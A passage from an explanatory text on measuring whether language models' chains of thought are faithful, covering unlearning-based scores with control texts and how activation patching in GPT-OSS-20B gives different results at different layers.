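of chains, even if no sentence had anything to do with the answer. Some of the 4.3% may be legitimate, since other questions can depend on the same fact. But the question under test may also be more exposed than the others, because the unlearned sentence shares its topic and vocabulary.

A control task measures this by unlearning text that should not count as a reason for the answer. For the spoon question, that could be an irrelevant sentence, such as "Whales feed their young with milk", or the original words in random order, "heat well metals conduct". Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) found that the unlearning measure gives substantial scores even with these kinds of text, so a changed answer is not enough to call a step faithful. Tutek and colleagues had presented their score as a lower bound on true faithfulness, assuming that the changes came from valid interventions.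 The control tasks put that assumption in doubt.

The obvious correction is to subtract:

corrected score = score for the real step − score for the control text.

If making a model unlearn its real reasoning steps changed 40% of answers, and making it unlearn irrelevant text of the same length changed 25%, only 15 percentage points would be specific to the steps. The unlearning should be equally strong for both texts, or the difference may only reflect how much the parameters changed.

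Unlearning irrelevant text measures the general damage that unlearning causes. Shuffled text keeps the words "metals" and "heat", so unlearning it may also weaken a real association that the model uses. Subtracting the shuffled-text score could therefore remove part of a true effect, leaving only what the sentence contributes as a statement, beyond the contribution of its words.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. Tutek and colleagues note that the method may have failed to remove the knowledge, the model may have had a second line of reasoning, or the chain of thought may have been unfaithful.

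### The same step at different layers

Kang and colleagues found that even a precisely targeted patch can give opposite results depending on where in the network it is applied. When they changed a number in the text of GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought for addition problems, the model often kept its original sum. They then made the equivalent change to the internal state at that number, one layer at a time.

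Patching any layer from 5 to 19 usually made the model give the sum that fitted the changed number. Patching an earlier or later layer usually left the original sum unchanged. Someone who tested only layer 2 would conclude that the model's answer doesn't depend on this step, while someone who tested only layer 10 would conclude that it does.

They suggest that the early layers check whether the number fits the rest of the chain. A change made before that check would let the model attend elsewhere, while a change made after it would go undetected. Their experiment with frozen attention patterns supports this. Patches in the late layers have no effect, even if the step was essential, because the model has already extracted the information it uses from the number.

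The peak in the middle layers could partly be an artefact of patching. A state from layer 10 may hold information about the surrounding sum as well as the number, and so push the model towards the new result more strongly than the number alone would. Patching in a middle-layer state for the same number from an unrelated sum would test this. If the model still gave the result that fitted the changed number, the number itself would be the likely cause.
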